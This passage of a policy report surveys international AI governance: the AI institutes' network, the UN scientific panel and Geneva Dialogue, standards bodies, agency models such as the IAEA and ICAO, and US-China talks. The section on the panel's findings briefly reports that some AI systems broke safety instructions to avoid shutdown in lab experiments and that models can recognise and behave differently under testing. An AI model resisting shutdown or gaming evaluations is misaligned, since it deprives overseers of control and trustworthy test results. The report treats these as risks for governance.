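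In 2024 the network also published a joint statement on assessing the risks of advanced AI, calling for transparent, reproducible assessments. Its members have since moved away from the word "safety". Britain renamed its body the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the United States renamed its own the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) that June. In December 2025 the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name describes the work its members still agree on, and probably makes it easier for the American government to stay. But a network devoted to measurement has less of a mandate to warn about the risks it measures.

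Governments at Bletchley also commissioned a scientific review, which became the International AI Safety Report. More than 100 experts contributed to the second full edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026). Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD each nominated an adviser, but the experts had full discretion over the content. Governments could not remove sentences, which they can do with an IPCC summary. But because they never approved the findings, they can more easily ignore them.

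Researchers have used a similar approach to decide what to study next. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2026) includes methods for assessing the risk of losing control of AI and secure facilities for testing it. A research agenda is easier to agree on than a rule because it doesn't require anyone to take a product off the market.

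The international standards bodies ISO and IEC write AI standards through a joint committee called SC 42. The committee's best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001 of 2023, sets out how an organisation should manage its AI work, for instance by assigning responsibilities, assessing risks and auditing itself. An auditor can certify that a company follows these procedures. The standard does not set a level of dangerous capability at which a company must stop, so a reckless company could in principle describe its procedures as well as a careful one does.

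The OECD contributes mostly through shared vocabulary and disclosure. Its member governments adopted principles for trustworthy AI in 2019, and the EU based the definition of AI in its binding law largely on the OECD's. The OECD also runs a reporting system for the G7's Hiroshima process, in which companies publish answers to questions about how they manage risk. The G7 updated that system in May 2026, but *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) points out that G7 leaders did not mention it in their June summit texts.

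| Product | What it obliges anyone to do |
|---|---|
| Summit declarations | Nothing enforceable; governments make a political promise |
| Companies' Seoul commitments | Nothing enforceable; a company that breaks its promise may lose trust |
| Joint tests by the institutes | Nothing; developers may use or ignore the results |
| International AI Safety Report | Nothing; governments need not even reply |
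| ISO/IEC 42001 | A company must follow it to keep its certificate, or if a law or contract requires it |
| OECD principles and reporting | Governments make a political commitment; companies choose whether to report |

National governments could make this technical work binding, but the United States has chosen not to. A June 2026 executive order created a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government up to 30 days' access to certain models before release. The order expressly rules out compulsory licensing. CAISI has separate testing agreements with five leading developers, and Tanner and colleagues found it unclear whether the new scheme would connect to that testing.

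### A panel to assess and a Dialogue to talk

The UN General Assembly tried to involve countries beyond those that build AI. In August 2025 it adopted, without a vote, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), which set up two bodies. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assesses existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts. In the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, governments discuss policy with companies, scientists and campaigners for up to two days a year.

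The panel has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity for three years. The Secretary-General recommends them and the Assembly appoints them, and no more than two may come from the same country or employer. They must disclose conflicts of interest. Each year they write a report that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" and present it to the Dialogue. The panel and the Dialogue may deal only with non-military AI.

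The separation protects the scientists from having to negotiate, but governments argued over how far it should go. Tony Oweke, who represented developing countries in UN talks on AI, describes the dispute in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Developing countries wanted a loose link through which governments could guide the panel, while richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. They settled on a resolution that left the panel's working methods largely undefined.

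Almost everyone agreed that the panel should be independent of large technology companies, but Oweke notes that four of its members work mainly for American ones. Banning company employees would have excluded some of the people who know AI systems best. The ozone treaty's technical panels also rely on industry engineers, although those engineers advise on limits that governments have already decided to impose.

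The General Assembly appointed the panel's members on 12 February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions. The United States, which had demanded a recorded vote, and Paraguay voted against. The American delegate called the panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026). She added that the United States would "not cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian regimes might influence, as Newsday (2026) reported.

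The panel can only publish reports, so the fear of lost authority is hard to justify. The American government may have worried that those reports would later be used to justify regulation, which is a more reasonable concern. It had not rejected international texts on AI altogether, since it endorsed the New Delhi Declaration nine days after the vote. Holding a vote meant that one country could not prevent the panel from starting work, as it could have under a consensus rule, but it could not secure the willing participation of the United States, which has most of the world's AI computing power.

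### What the panel found about catastrophic harm

The panel published its first findings on 1 July 2026, less than four months after its first meeting, whereas an IPCC assessment takes six or seven years. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) states that the gap between AI's capabilities and the methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes".

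AI could lead to catastrophe through misuse, by giving inexperienced people the skills for serious cyberattacks or work with dangerous biology. The other route is loss of control, and the panel found no reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems. In laboratory experiments, some systems have broken their safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Leading models can also increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, which makes good test results harder to trust.

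The panel did not estimate how likely a catastrophe is. Laboratory experiments can show that a behaviour is possible, but they are weak evidence of how often it would occur in ordinary use. The panel found that AI is lowering the expertise needed for biological weapons, but that the risk of an intentional pandemic remains poorly understood. Its mandate also kept it from examining military use of such weapons.

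Yoshua Bengio, one of the panel's two chairs, gave a more forceful warning in a United Nations (2026) press release, saying that science "currently cannot guarantee" that AI will not cause catastrophic harm as it grows more capable. That does not make catastrophe likely, since scientists can guarantee very little about any new technology. But the lack of a guarantee matters more for AI because, as the panel also found, companies design most of the safety tests for their own models, and government experts mainly receive the data developers choose to share.

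The panel describes the result as an "evidence dilemma", in which governments that wait for clear evidence may find it is too late to act. If Barrett and Dannenberg's threshold games are a fair guide, this uncertainty itself makes cooperation harder. Nobody knows at what level of capability AI becomes catastrophic, so each government can hope that its own developers have not reached it. Better measurement might therefore help cooperation more than another general warning would.

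### What Geneva produced

The first Global Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. More than 60 ministers and delegations from 163 countries attended, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The organisers received over 1,500 written submissions beforehand. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank building countries' capacity first, and that most other groups put safety first.

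The meeting did not negotiate a declaration. Its two chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, wrote a summary instead, so no delegation had to accept every sentence and none could block the text. They listed four areas of emerging agreement, which UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* sets out:

- AI could bring large benefits if governments weigh them against the risks and build capacity as well as access.
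- Unequal computing power, data and skills determine which countries can develop AI and benefit from it.
- Governments must consider human rights, and especially the protection of children, throughout an AI system's life.
- No government or company can govern AI alone, and the UN is a distinctive place to bring them together.

None of the four deals specifically with catastrophic harm, although safe and trustworthy AI was one of the meeting's main themes and the panel presented its warning there. Even the broad language on rights hid differences. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) found that the EU and Australia stressed human rights, while the statements of Japan, Türkiye and the main group of developing countries did not mention them. It identified access to AI as the theme most likely to produce commitments.

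South Korea and Saint Kitts and Nevis will chair the second Dialogue in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, and the panel plans to publish its next annual report in time for it. The chairs have a harder task than their predecessors because the founding resolution directs them to hold talks among governments "to agree on common understandings" about priorities. Those understandings will inform a wider UN review of digital policy in September 2027, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026). That review may also decide whether the panel and the Dialogue continue.

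Governments that dislike the UN process have other options. The United States and 34 other countries signed a joint statement in June 2026 that favoured a pro-growth approach to AI. In July, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed and wants to base in Shanghai.

### An IAEA, an IPCC or an ICAO for AI

Several proposals would model a stronger body on existing agencies. In May 2023 OpenAI's leaders suggested that the most powerful AI projects would eventually need something like the IAEA. This body would inspect systems above a certain level of capability or computing power, require audits and restrict how companies deploy them.

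The case for this model depends on hardware. Nuclear inspectors can account for uranium because it is scarce and physical, and the most advanced AI has also needed a scarce physical input, huge numbers of specialised chips. The UN panel found that at several steps in making these chips, a single company holds 80 per cent or more of the world market. An agency could therefore track large clusters of chips and ask their owners what they were training. Rival governments would then have some evidence that the others were keeping a promise to slow down or test first.

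But counting chips would be a much weaker guide to danger than accounting for plutonium is, because better methods let developers get more from the same chips, and anyone can copy a finished model once its developer has released it. Inspectors would also need to test models, which may behave differently under test. More fundamentally, the IAEA checks promises that governments have already made, and governments have not agreed on a limit on AI for inspectors to check. The countries with the most to inspect would also have to let inspectors in.

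An IPCC for AI would require much less of governments, and the UN panel is already close to one. A shared assessment is most useful to countries that cannot test frontier models themselves, and it can begin before governments agree on any rules. But it relies on existing research, and companies hold much of the important evidence. A panel with no right to see that evidence may accurately describe last year's models but miss what developers are about to release.

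The third model is the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which sets standards for air travel. Two-thirds of its 36-member council can adopt a technical standard, which takes effect unless a majority of member states disapprove. A country that cannot comply may declare how its practice differs from the standard. ICAO audits how well governments supervise aviation, and governments inspect their own airlines. Other countries can refuse flights from places where supervision is poor.

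*International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Robert Trager and colleagues, adapts this approach. It proposes an international body that would certify countries whose AI regulation met minimum standards. Members would ban imports of products that used AI from uncertified countries. This would give governments a commercial reason to regulate well without foreign inspectors entering their companies' laboratories.

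Certifying AI the way regulators certify aircraft would be difficult because AI researchers do not yet have comparable tests. Aviation regulators can draw on decades of tests and accident investigations, and they broadly agree on what makes an aircraft safe. Trade penalties would also be hard to use against the United States or China, because most countries depend on one or both for AI. A ban would immediately affect a small country that failed certification, but might never be imposed on a leading power.

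All three models face disagreement about the risk. Rishi Sunak's government focused the first summit on catastrophic risks, but many governments now care more about access, and some American officials regard international regulation as the bigger threat. The IMO's experience with shipping emissions suggests that a new agency would not settle this disagreement, though it could still do useful work where interests overlap. For example, no government wants a terrorist to get help with a pathogen from an AI model, so even governments that disagree about regulation could share methods for testing whether models provide such help.

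Companies' expertise is a good reason to include them in technical work on AI, but a poor reason to let them set the limits. They produced 91 per cent of notable AI models in 2025, by the UN panel's figures. The American delegate in Geneva said that companies often understand AI development better than governments do, according to the G20 Interfaith Forum's *The First UN Global AI Dialogue Day 2, Part 2*. The chemical industry helped design the inspections of its own plants, but chemical weapons inspectors have a legal right of entry. Most of the AI institutes' access, by contrast, depends on agreements with the developers.

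### A deal between the leading powers

The United States and China could try to reach an agreement without waiting for other countries. Together they had about 90 per cent of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters in 2025, by the UN panel's count. They can also discuss military AI, which the UN panel and Dialogue cannot. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2024 that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

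After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for handling AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Donald Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were necessary but gave no details. China's account said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).

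US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America (2026) found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks. The leaders may have agreed in private, but a spoken promise gives officials no exact wording to apply. For instance, it is unclear whether a human would have to approve each strike or only the general plan.

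A deal between the United States and China would face fewer potential vetoes than one among 193 countries, and a channel for discussing incidents could help even if the two governments agreed on little else. If an AI agent attacked a network in one country, officials there could ask the other government whether it had ordered the attack before retaliating. But having only two members would make any deal fragile, because either side could end it and no neutral agency would check what they do. Other countries would also have no say over limits meant to protect them, and the deal would not bind developers outside the United States and China.
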